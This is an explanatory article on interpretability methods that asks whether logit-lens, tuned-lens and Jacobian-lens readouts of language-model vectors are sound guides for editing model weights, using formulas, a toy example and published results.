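# Can vocabulary-projection readouts justify editing model weights?

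## What a vocabulary readout shows and what a weight edit changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Between input and output, the model computes vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people cannot interpret just by looking at them. Vocabulary projection is a family of methods for interpreting these vectors. Each method scores every token in the model's vocabulary against a vector, and the highest-scoring tokens roughly describe it. Researchers developed these methods to describe what models compute, but some now also use them to decide how to change a model's stored parameters, for instance to stop it from reproducing a memorized passage or to remove a concept.

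A vocabulary readout can be useful even if it describes only part of what the model is doing, but a weight edit affects whatever text the model processes afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, notes that the logit lens and the tuned lens, the two older forms of projection, have seen little use for intervention, and treats both as primarily decoding tools. Whether such tools can also guide edits depends on how an edit's effects reach the output, which takes some knowledge of the architecture to understand.

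### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers.

Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: its components, called heads, take a weighted mix of the vectors at the current and earlier positions and add a transformed version to the current one. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on one position at a time. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, write its output as a sum over neurons:

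$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the output vector of neuron $i$, which is part of the model's weights and stays the same for every input. The activation coefficient $a_i(x)$ is a single number that depends on the input $x$. The neuron adds $a_i(x)v_i$ to the residual stream, so its contribution always lies along the same line, and the coefficient sets its size and which of the two directions it takes.

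In older networks the coefficient often could not fall below zero. Recent model families such as Llama, OLMo and Gemma use gated neurons instead, whose coefficient is the product of two numbers:

$$a_i(x) = \sigma(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the normalized residual stream entering the block, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function that stays close to zero for most negative inputs. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) explains that the gate controls whether the neuron fires, and $w_{\text{in}}$ determines the sign.

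After the last layer, the final normalization divides the residual stream by its overall size and rescales each coordinate. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the common variant as $\mathrm{norm}(z) = \Gamma z / r(z)$, where $r(z)$ is the root-mean-square size of the vector and $\Gamma$ holds the learned rescaling factors. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then converts the result into one score per token, called a logit. The matrix holds a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$, and the logit of $t$ is the inner product of $u_t$ with the normalized residual stream. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

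### The logit lens

Because the residual stream has the same length at every layer, one can apply these last operations to it early. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed doing so in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, and named the method the logit lens. For the residual stream $h_l$ at layer $l$, the readout is

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l))$$

The readout was meant to show how a prediction forms. On GPT-2, the earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, the middle layers often gave a plausible next token, and the later layers refined it. For example, after the words "We train GPT-3, an aut", the intermediate readout favored "oreceptor" before the later layers produced "oregressive".

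Nostalgebraist points out in the post that one could build a model with exactly the same behavior in which each layer first rotates the residual stream arbitrarily, and the lens would return gibberish. Nostalgebraist suggests that trained models tend not to do this because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and because a common training penalty on large weights favors many small changes over a few big ones. Both tend to keep the coordinates stable from layer to layer, but neither guarantees it. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name the assumption that layers share coordinates as the main limitation of vocabulary projection.

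The post cautions that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". In one example, GPT-2 is given a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs and then begins again. The model correctly predicts the second "plasma", yet that token ranks low in the readout until the very last layers. The model must have held the information until then in a form that the lens did not decode. Anyone using the lens to find where to edit "plasma" would therefore have found little in the middle layers.

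Researchers also apply the same projection to weights, without any input text. The inner product $u_t^\top v_i$ scores token $t$ against the output vector of neuron $i$, and the top-scoring tokens often look coherent. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that boosts "press", "news" and "media". By the usual convention, which Avrahamy and colleagues also state, the neuron promotes the highest-scoring tokens and suppresses the lowest-scoring ones. For a gated neuron, this holds only when the coefficient is positive. When it is negative, the neuron suppresses the highest-scoring tokens and promotes the lowest-scoring ones.

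### From describing a vector to changing it

A list of tokens can serve as evidence for three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that a vector is associated with certain words. The arithmetic is nearly enough to establish this, since adding $v_i$ raises the scores of "press" and "news". A stronger claim is that this neuron is responsible for some behavior and is therefore the component to change. A clear association doesn't establish that, because the model may hardly use it. The strongest claim is that adding a particular vector $D$ to $v_i$ will change the model's text in the intended way. Choosing the right neuron doesn't establish this either, because it leaves open which vector to add.

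Claims about responsibility ordinarily rest on interventions. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one internal activation with its value from a run on another prompt, and measures how the output changes. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If inserting an activation from the Italian prompt moves the French answer from "Paris" toward "Rome", the activation carries information that distinguishes the two. (The test cannot detect what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.) Ablation is the simpler procedure of setting an activation to zero or to its average. Zhang and colleagues write the measured effect of either intervention as

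$$\Delta F = F(\mathrm{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

where $F$ is an output such as a token's logit, $o$ is the original activation and $\tilde{o}$ its replacement. They rate the causal strength of such tests as "strong" and that of vocabulary projection as "correlational".

A weight edit changes a component's total effect on a logit. This includes its direct effect, which is what it adds without passing through later layers, and everything later layers do as a consequence. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the logit lens measures only the direct effect. They also regard any description of a component's role as a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

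A weight edit changes the stored parameters, so it lasts beyond a single run of the model, unlike patching or ablation. The software tool *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) lets a user go directly from reading vectors to intervening on them. The user types a keyword, and the tool finds the output vectors whose projected tokens match it. For a preselected set of strongly contributing vectors, the user can then switch a vector off, which sets its coefficient to zero, or on, which sets the coefficient to the largest value in that layer. The switch works only while the model is running, and the user can reverse it. Overwriting $v_i$ with zeros in the stored weights would have the same effect as keeping the vector switched off for every future text.

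### What an edit does to a logit

Suppose that someone replaces $v_i$ in layer $l$ with $v_i + D$. On input $x$ the neuron used to add $a_i(x)\,v_i$ to the residual stream, and it now adds $a_i(x)(v_i + D)$. The stream just after the layer therefore shifts by $a_i(x)\,D$. The remaining layers process this shift along with everything else. If the shift is small, their combined effect on it is approximately linear, and a matrix $J_l(x)$, the Jacobian of the final-layer residual stream with respect to the stream at layer $l$, describes it. An inner product with $u_t$ then gives the change in the logit of token $t$:

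$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit}_t(x) \approx a_i(x)\cdot u_t^\top J_l(x)\, D$$

The plain vocabulary projection gives only $u_t^\top D$. Using it to predict the effect of an edit means setting $a_i(x)$ to one and $J_l(x)$ to the identity matrix for all inputs. Setting $J_l(x)$ to the identity is partly justified because every layer adds to the stream. $J_l(x)$ therefore equals the identity plus a term for what later layers contribute, and that term vanishes after the last layer. This makes the projection a reasonable guide to edits near the output, but a less reliable one the more computation follows the edit. Setting $a_i(x)$ to one has no similar justification, because a neuron's output vector contains no information about when the neuron fires.

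The missing factors are not hard to obtain for any one text. *Backward Lens* (2024) sets out the relevant fact about backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training: the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of the matrix's input and an error signal that later layers send back. In the present case, the gradient of the logit with respect to $v_i$ is $a_i(x)\,J_l(x)^\top u_t$, which contains both factors and takes one backward pass. The difficulty is that they belong to the text, and an edit has to serve all texts with a single $D$. (The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), replaces $J_l(x)$ with an average over many prompts.)

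*Steer2Edit* (2026) describes a method for turning activation directions into weight edits. It breaks the simplest kind of edit to a weight matrix into an output direction, an input direction and a size. The output direction is what the edit writes, and the input direction determines which inputs trigger it. Changing one neuron's output vector is a special case in which the editor can choose any output direction but must keep the neuron's existing trigger. If the editor picked that neuron for its top tokens, they have accepted its trigger without examining it.

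### A small example

Consider an invented model whose residual stream has only two coordinates. The token to suppress is a surname with $u_t = (1, 2)$. The editor adds $D = (-0.2, -0.4)$ to the output vector of one neuron. The projection of this change is $u_t^\top D = -0.2 - 0.8 = -1$, which looks like suppression. On four texts, the edit has the following effects:

| Text | $a_i(x)$ | Later layers | $u_t^\top J_l(x) D$ | Change in logit |
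|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter | 3 | pass the shift on unchanged | −1 | −3 |
| A news report | −2 | pass the shift on unchanged | −1 | +2 |
| A court filing | 3 | reverse the second coordinate | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| A recipe | 0 | pass the shift on unchanged | −1 | 0 |

With the other logits held fixed, the odds of the surname fall to about a twentieth of their original value in the letter and rise about sevenfold in the news report. The effect reverses because the vector $D$, which is the same in both cases, has a positive coefficient in the letter and a negative one in the news report.

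Such sign changes occur in real models. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can activate strongly in either direction, so it adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. Weakly negative values also matter. Smooth activation functions return small negative numbers for some negative inputs, and researchers have often treated these numbers as zero. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that zeroing only the negative inputs to these functions, in a selected group of neurons, sharply lowered scores on two grammar tests but harmed performance on tasks unrelated to grammar comparatively little.

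An editor can correct for the sign on a known text, as Hakimi and colleagues do by choosing the direction of the edit according to the sign of $a_i(x)$ on the passage they want to suppress. But the edit then pushes toward the unwanted token wherever the same neuron fires with the opposite sign.

The court filing in the table illustrates the other missing factor. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) discusses the same problem for attention heads. Later heads can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, and when they cancel it, the direct score can have the wrong sign. Later MLP layers are a more serious problem because some contributions favor the answer only after an MLP has transformed them, and no linear readout of the earlier vector can reveal these contributions.

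### What the formula leaves out

Even with both factors, the formula is an approximation because it ignores the final normalization, which divides all logits by a number that the edit itself may change. *Logit-Contribution Scoring* treats this rescaling as roughly constant across heads at a given step, so that it distorts magnitudes but preserves rankings. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the distortion by comparing the usual linear estimate of each attention head's direct effect with the effect of actually removing the head's direct contribution. In the original model, the two differed by 49% of the true effect on average, with a confidence interval of 30% to 66%. In a version retrained to work without normalization, the difference was zero. An error the size of the original model's may be tolerable when identifying which heads matter most, but less so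 when deciding how large to make $D$.

Some neurons affect the output mainly through normalization. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studies "entropy neurons", whose output vectors barely project onto the vocabulary. These neurons change the overall size of the residual stream, and with it the scale of all the logits. Someone relying on a vocabulary readout would conclude that such a neuron does almost nothing and is safe to overwrite.

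The formula also follows a single position, although an edited neuron acts at every position in the text. Attention then carries the shifts at earlier words forward. To first order, the change in the logit at position $p$ is a sum over all positions $s$ up to and including $p$:

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit}_{t,p}(x) \approx \sum_{s \le p} a_{i,s}(x)\cdot u_t^\top J_l^{\,s \to p}(x)\, D$$

The coefficient can be positive at one word and negative at the next, so the terms may reinforce each other or cancel. Long texts have many such terms, and the plain projection leaves out all those from earlier positions.

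Finally, the approximation holds for small changes. Zhang and colleagues note that the error of a first-order estimate grows with the square of the change, and that the effects of real interventions can differ from the estimate. But people who edit weights seldom want small changes. An edit meant to stop a model from producing its top-ranked token has to change that token's logit enough for another token to overtake it, and a change that large may well push later neurons into a different regime.

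### Why a misreading costs more in the weights

Suppose a researcher projects a neuron onto the vocabulary, sees a list of surnames and labels it a surname neuron, but the neuron also helps with punctuation in legal texts. The label is incomplete and may mislead other researchers for a while, but it doesn't change the model's behavior, and anyone can revise it. If the researcher instead rewrites the neuron's output vector based on the label, the residual stream changes by $a_i(x)\,D$ wherever the neuron is active, including in legal texts that nobody examined.

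Hakimi and colleagues aimed one of their edits to OLMo-7B, an open model, at suppressing a memorized passage. Before the edit, the model completed a list of law firms ending in "Mishcon" with the correct token, "de", at a probability of about 93%. Afterwards the probability was effectively zero. They chose this case for its severity and do not present it as typical. A test on the memorized passage alone could not have exposed this failure, because it samples the coefficient and the later layers' response on one text, while the edit applies to every text.

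## Where the logit lens and the tuned lens misread a layer

With the logit lens, a token's rank often doesn't mean the same thing after layer 5 as after layer 25. This makes it unreliable to choose which layer to edit by reading the residual stream after every layer and picking the first one where the token of interest ranks highest. The tuned lens corrects much of this problem, but the way researchers train it creates a new one.

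### Why the final readout can fail on early layers

Let $F_k$ be the vector that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. In a model with $L$ layers, the final logits are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F_k\Big)$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logit lens is the expression for the model's final logits with the sum of the later layers' updates set to zero. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later layers add a similar vector for every text, the final readout comes to rely on that constant, which the logit lens leaves out.

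The missing constant may explain why the logit lens underrates common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) averaged each token's probability over many Wikipedia passages. In the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, the logit lens gave frequent tokens far less probability than the final output did. If later layers normally add a constant that makes frequent tokens more probable, a readout that omits it would show this shortfall.

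The directions that carry information also shift between layers, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. They measured it with covariance matrices, which describe how the coordinates of the residual stream vary together across texts. In Pythia 12B, the matrices of two layers differed more the farther apart the layers were, and the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from those before it. Training fits the unembedding matrix to the last layer's coordinates, so using it on earlier layers may misread them.

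A few very large coordinates make this worse. In Pythia 12B, two such coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance. They affect the readout through the final normalization, whose rescaling factors were learned on last-layer vectors. If all 1,600 coordinates of a residual stream equal 1, its root-mean-square size is 1. Raising one coordinate to 400 raises that size to about 10, so normalization shrinks the other coordinates to a tenth and leaves the outlier at about 40. The model can compensate for this by the last layer, but a lens applied earlier decodes the vector without that compensation. The outlier then adds a large term to every token's logit, and this term favors the same tokens regardless of the text.

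### Models on which the logit lens broke down

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but in 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Including the model's last layer in the readout helped only partly. On a sample text from Belrose and colleagues, this extended version gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

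Belrose and colleagues found a similar problem in two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of these models' layers, the readout's top-ranked token was often the one the model had just read. Someone editing weights who saw "bank" ranked first might conclude that the layer promotes "bank" as the next word, when the readout only reflects that "bank" is the current one.

Even where the lists look sensible, the lens can lean consistently toward certain tokens. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once under the lens and once in the final output. They then computed the KL divergence between the two averages:

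$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

This is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree, and it grows as $q$ gives too little probability to tokens that $p$ favors. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ in size by a factor of about 75, were only 0.0068 bits apart. With a bias of several bits, a token can rise in the ranking from one layer to the next merely because the bias is shrinking.

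### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It inserts a correction before the final readout:

$$q_l(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

The matrix $A_l$ converts the coordinates of layer $l$ into those of the last layer, which addresses drift and outliers. The vector $b_l$ stands in for what the later layers add on average. Each layer has its own pair, and training chooses the pair that minimizes

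$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,q_l(x))\big]$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's final distribution on text $x$. Because the target is the model's own output, and not the true next word, the lens has no incentive to learn things that the model doesn't know.

Tuned lenses take little compute to train. Each starts out identical to the logit lens and is trained for 250 steps of gradient descent, on about 66 million tokens in total. Belrose and colleagues trained a full set in less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. They also found that neighboring layers can share a lens with little loss in performance, which suggests that drift is gradual. Using one layer's lens on another reduced performance more when the two layers' covariance matrices were less alike (the rank correlation between similarity and the reduction was −0.78).

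The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens. It also had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token, at every depth of the Pythia models and of the larger GPT-NeoX-20B. Perplexity fell steadily from layer to layer, and the lens gave usable predictions even for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives figures for a 12-layer model, showing how often each lens ranked the correct next token first over 204,800 tokens:

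| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The same data are evidence against editing a layer just because a token first appears there. Under the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first at some layer in about 47% of cases, but it ranked first in the model's final output in only 39%. In the other 8% or so, it ranked first at an earlier layer and then dropped.

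### Testing the lens by intervention

A lens can predict the final output well by using information the model doesn't use. Suppose two coordinates always rise and fall together in ordinary text, but later layers read only one of them. A tuned lens may rely on either, and editing the unread coordinate would not change the model's output. Belrose and colleagues therefore checked whether the directions that influence the lens's output also influence the model's.

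Their method, causal basis extraction, erases a direction $v$ from the residual stream by setting the component along $v$ to its average over a dataset. If $r(h,v)$ is the vector after erasure, the influence of $v$ on a function $f$ is

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big]$$

$f$ can be either the lens or the remaining layers of the model. The researchers used an optimizer to find the direction with the most influence on the lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They erased each direction inside the model and measured the effect on its output.

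At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. However, even the directions that barely affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so someone who assumes a direction is safe to change because it has little effect on the lens could still do some damage.

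A direction might also influence both but in different ways, for instance by raising "dog" in the lens and "cat" in the output. Stimulus-response alignment tests for this. The stimulus $S$ is the change in the lens's log-probabilities after an intervention, and the response $R$ is the change in the model's. Alignment is the cosine similarity of the two, after centering and with each token weighted by its original probability in the final output:

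$$\mathrm{sim}(S,R) = \frac{\langle S,R\rangle_w}{\|S\|_w\,\|R\|_w}$$

Belrose and colleagues replaced the part of the residual stream along the lens's ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another text. They then measured the alignment between the resulting changes in the lens's prediction and in the model's final output, where a value of 1 means that the changes are proportional. In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher in later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens throughout.

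These are good reasons to prefer the tuned lens for finding directions the model uses, at least in small models, but they are weaker evidence about weight edits. Replacing a component with its average, or with its value from another text, keeps the residual stream fairly close to vectors the model normally produces, while a weight edit can push it further away. Alignment is also weakest in the early layers, where the logit lens most needs correcting.

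Belrose and colleagues tried using both lenses to choose edits, with mixed results. They projected the output vectors of OPT-125M's neurons onto the vocabulary, scored the top tokens for toxicity, and set the coefficients of the most toxic neurons to zero. Disabling 20 neurons reduced the toxicity rate of the model's text from 0.50 to 0.43 when they chose the neurons with the logit lens, and to 0.39 when they used the tuned lens. Perplexity hardly changed. On four other small models, neither lens produced a significant reduction, so the tuned lens's better predictions led to a better edit on one of the five models.

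### The cost of predicting the final output

People editing a model's weights sometimes look for an intermediate concept that the model uses but does not output. Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the Jacobian lens, argue that the tuned lens is poorly suited to this because its training objective is correlational. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarizes their finding that, on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of that step. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it does this more than the logit lens does.

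The tuned lens can in effect carry out the last step of a model's reasoning before the model does. Suppose a model reads "The currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is the", and a middle layer represents both France and the topic of currency, but no layer has combined them yet. In ordinary text, a representation of France often precedes "Paris", "French" or "euro", so the lens's trained map raises the score of each by, say, 2. For the same reason, the currency topic adds 2 to "dollar", "yen" and "euro". The map sums these contributions, so "euro" comes first with a score of 4. "France" may not appear at all, since the model is not about to write it.

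Someone using this readout to locate the link between France and the euro would edit the wrong layer, along the wrong direction. Ignoring normalization, the direction that raises "euro" in the lens is $A_l^\top u_{\text{euro}}$, which mixes the representation of France with that of currency. Suppressing it could disrupt the model's predictions on texts about French cooking or the price of the yen.

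The objective also affects what the lens shows when a layer contains little information about the next token. If $q$ could not depend on the text, the best choice would be the average of $p(x)$ over all texts, which puts common words at the top. The vector $b_l$ can supply something close to this average by itself. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that more than 75% of the tuned lens's top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. The logit lens, by contrast, mostly ranked rare tokens first in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its failure to decode those layers and to most of the vocabulary being rare.

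They interpret the tuned lens's lists as evidence that the model starts with statistical guesses, which later layers refine. As evidence, they show that each token's average probability under the lens matches its average in the final output. But the training objective would produce this match even for a layer that contained no information. They also retrained the lens with the word "the" counting a thousand times less in the loss, and "the" remained the second most common top-ranked token in early layers. This is stronger evidence, although the lens's learned bias $b_l$, fitted to other common words, could also raise "the" if its unembedding vector points in a similar direction to theirs. This matters for editing because $b_l$ is part of the lens, so changing the layer's weights won't remove the source of a token that comes from $b_l$.

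Fitted lenses can score well even when they return uninformative tokens. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes an apparent success in which the top five tokens were only filler, such as commas and spaces. Only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 test prompts, and the post traces the weights responsible to two of GPT-2's known outlier coordinates.

### Image inputs

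The tuned lens's advantage also depends on the type of input. Vision-language models divide an image into patches, turn each patch into a vector called a visual token, and feed these vectors to a language model alongside the words. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured how often at least one of a lens's top five tokens described the patch or something related to it. GPT-5 was the judge, and it agreed with human annotators 84% of the time.

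Their own method, LatentLens, does not use the unembedding matrix. It compares a visual token with a stored collection of the language model's internal vectors for words in real sentences, and returns the closest matches. The table shows the percentage of visual tokens that each method made interpretable, averaged over layers:

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Change from logit to tuned lens | LatentLens |
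|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | −9.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | −3.4 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3 8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | −0.8 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | +1.8 | 62.3 |

The tuned lens scored 1.8 points higher than the logit lens on one pair of language model and vision encoder, and lower on the other three. With OLMo-7B and CLIP, it improved the early layers, but its scores at layers 24 to 31 fell by 31 to 44 points. Limited training data may be partly responsible, since Krojer and colleagues trained these lenses on only about 1.15 million visual tokens. The lens's training objective may matter more. A tuned lens learns to imitate the model's output, but these vision-language models were trained to predict the words of a caption, so nothing required their output at an image patch to be a meaningful prediction.

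The high scores for LatentLens suggest that the layers contained describable content that both projections missed. An uninformative token list is therefore only weak evidence that a layer lacks a concept, and a weak reason to rule out editing that layer. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the content LatentLens finds affects what the model does, so their results also don't show which layer to edit.

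### DoLa and the assumption of gradual change

Some methods rely on how a token's probability changes across layers. DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues published in 2024, aims to make models more factual without changing their weights. It assumes that factual knowledge enters in the later layers and raises the probability of correct answers, though not always enough to put them first. DoLa therefore favors tokens whose probability has grown the most. At each step it takes the logit-lens distribution $q_P$ from the earlier layer that differs most from the final distribution $q_L$, and scores the plausible tokens by

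$$\log\frac{q_L(t)}{q_P(t)}$$

Suppose a wrong answer's probability goes from 0.2 in the earlier layer to 0.4 at the end, while the correct answer's goes from 0.01 to 0.3. The wrong answer's probability has doubled and the correct one's has grown thirtyfold, so DoLa picks the correct answer. But if both start at 0.001, they grow by factors of 400 and 300, and DoLa picks the wrong answer. DoLa can only help if the two probabilities change differently across the layers.

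Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models in *Steering off Course*. The original results covered only the Llama 1 family, where the method did help. On TruthfulQA, a test built around plausible falsehoods, the accuracy of Llama 1 7B rose from 26% to 32%. Pythia 6.9B also improved, from 23% to 26%, but lost three points on FACTOR, another test of factual accuracy. Of the other eight models, five showed no change on TruthfulQA and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. These figures use the best-scoring settings for each model, so if anything they overstate DoLa's benefit.

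The logit-lens curves suggest why the gains did not transfer. On TruthfulQA questions, the correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities until they began to rise sharply at the same layer. Dividing by their early probabilities therefore did little to separate them. The timing and shape of the curves also differed between models. In OLMo 7B, the late rise appeared early in training, by 100 billion tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, the lens gave its top token a probability of nearly 1 even in early layers. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an architectural difference that would explain these differences between models and found no clear pattern.

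Even on Llama 1's successors, where the lens produces readable lists, the right and wrong answers appear at the same layer. The curves are therefore no reason to think that editing that layer would change one answer without affecting the other.

### Choosing a layer to edit

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested the two lenses directly as guides to where to intervene. The interventions were temporary: Billa added a vector to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B while the model was running, to push it toward a chosen answer. The vector was the average difference between prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers. Billa tried all 26 layers and compared the most effective one with the layer at which each lens most often ranked the correct answer first. The percentages show how much of the best layer's effect each choice achieved:

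| Task | Best layer | Logit lens's choice | Tuned lens's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
| Sequences | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Word changes | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Geography | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |

The logit lens, though cruder, was the better guide for choosing a layer on four of the five tasks. On three of those four, the layer chosen with the tuned lens came before the best one, as expected if that lens shows answers early. Readings at layer 25, the last, are doubtful for both lenses. The logit lens should reproduce the model's output there, but on arithmetic it scored 57% and the model scored 66%. Both layer choices that had essentially no effect were layer 25.

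Billa's explanation is that the logit lens applies the same readout that the added vector will eventually pass through. This holds best near the output, as with any plain projection, and the best layers in the table are all among the last five. The logit lens identified layers where steering directly toward a token works. Those may not be the layers that compute the answer, so a weight edit there may only mask the result of earlier computation. Steering can also fail at a layer that contains the relevant information. A trained classifier identified the target answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect.

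The tuned lens has had some success at marking where a computation changes. Gupta and colleagues gave models a multiple-choice question with options A to D and replaced the residual stream at one layer with the vector from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter if they did this at an early layer, but answered with a sentiment beyond a certain depth. They predicted this depth by finding the first layer where the tuned lens's top-ranked tokens were exactly the valid options.

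The lens's prediction matched the patching result on GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but on Llama 3 8B it placed the transition too late. There the lens ranked "neutral", which was not one of the options, among the top sentiment answers, and sometimes showed an option letter in lowercase. The model had already made the transition, but the exact tokens that the rule required had not yet reached the top. An editor using only the lens could not have known that Llama 3 was the exception, so even a lens that has worked on several models needs a causal check on the model being edited.

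## Readouts that account for later layers

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, replaces the tuned lens's trained map with derivatives measured inside the model. It supplies an average of $J_l(x)$, the factor in the first-order edit formula that a plain projection sets to the identity. This makes it better justified as a guide to weight edits than either older lens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the Jacobian lens's token directions useful for intervention, but nearly all the interventions so far have changed activations in a running model, not weights.

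### How the Jacobian lens works

The lens starts from the Jacobian $J_l^{\,s \to p}(x)$ for one prompt, which relates the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $s$ to the final-layer stream at the same or a later position $p$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final vector changes with coordinate $j$ of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues compute it by backpropagation, with one backward pass per coordinate of the final vector, so a model the size of the largest GPT-2 would need 1,600 passes per prompt.

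They then average over source positions, over target positions, and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles training data:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,s,\,p \ge s}\big[J_l^{\,s \to p}(x)\big]$$

This leaves one matrix per layer. The remaining steps are those of the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For that model, the researchers measured effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the lists.

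The lens also gives each token $t$ a direction at every layer, $d_t = J_l^\top u_t$. Ignoring normalization, this is the direction in which a small step raises the token's logit most on average. Lens-based interventions add, remove or swap these lens vectors.

### What the average keeps and what it cancels

A Jacobian from a single prompt combines the model's general tendency to say a word with the way the model uses that word in that prompt. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, pushing the residual stream toward "France" may mainly raise "Paris". Averaging across a thousand varied prompts should largely cancel these prompt-specific effects and leave the tendency to say "France". The average suits weight edits in one respect, since they also apply across texts.

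The edit still acts through each text's own Jacobian. Suppose $D$ raises a token's logit by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens shows no effect on the token, even though the edit changes its logit in every text. *JLD* (2026), which fits a related lens to an image encoder, prevents this cancellation by squaring the responses before averaging. The squared average measures how much a direction matters but not whether it raises or lowers a given token's logit, so someone editing weights would want both the signed and squared averages.

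The average may also cover the wrong texts. If someone adds $D$ to the output vector of neuron $i$, the mean change in a token's logit is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[a_i(x)\cdot u_t^\top J_l(x)\,D\big]$$

The lens can substitute for this only if the coefficient $a_i(x)$ is unrelated to the Jacobian. If a neuron fires mostly in contracts, its effect depends mainly on how later layers respond in contracts, and a general corpus may contain few contracts.

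Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they show that

$$\|J_l v\| = m(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

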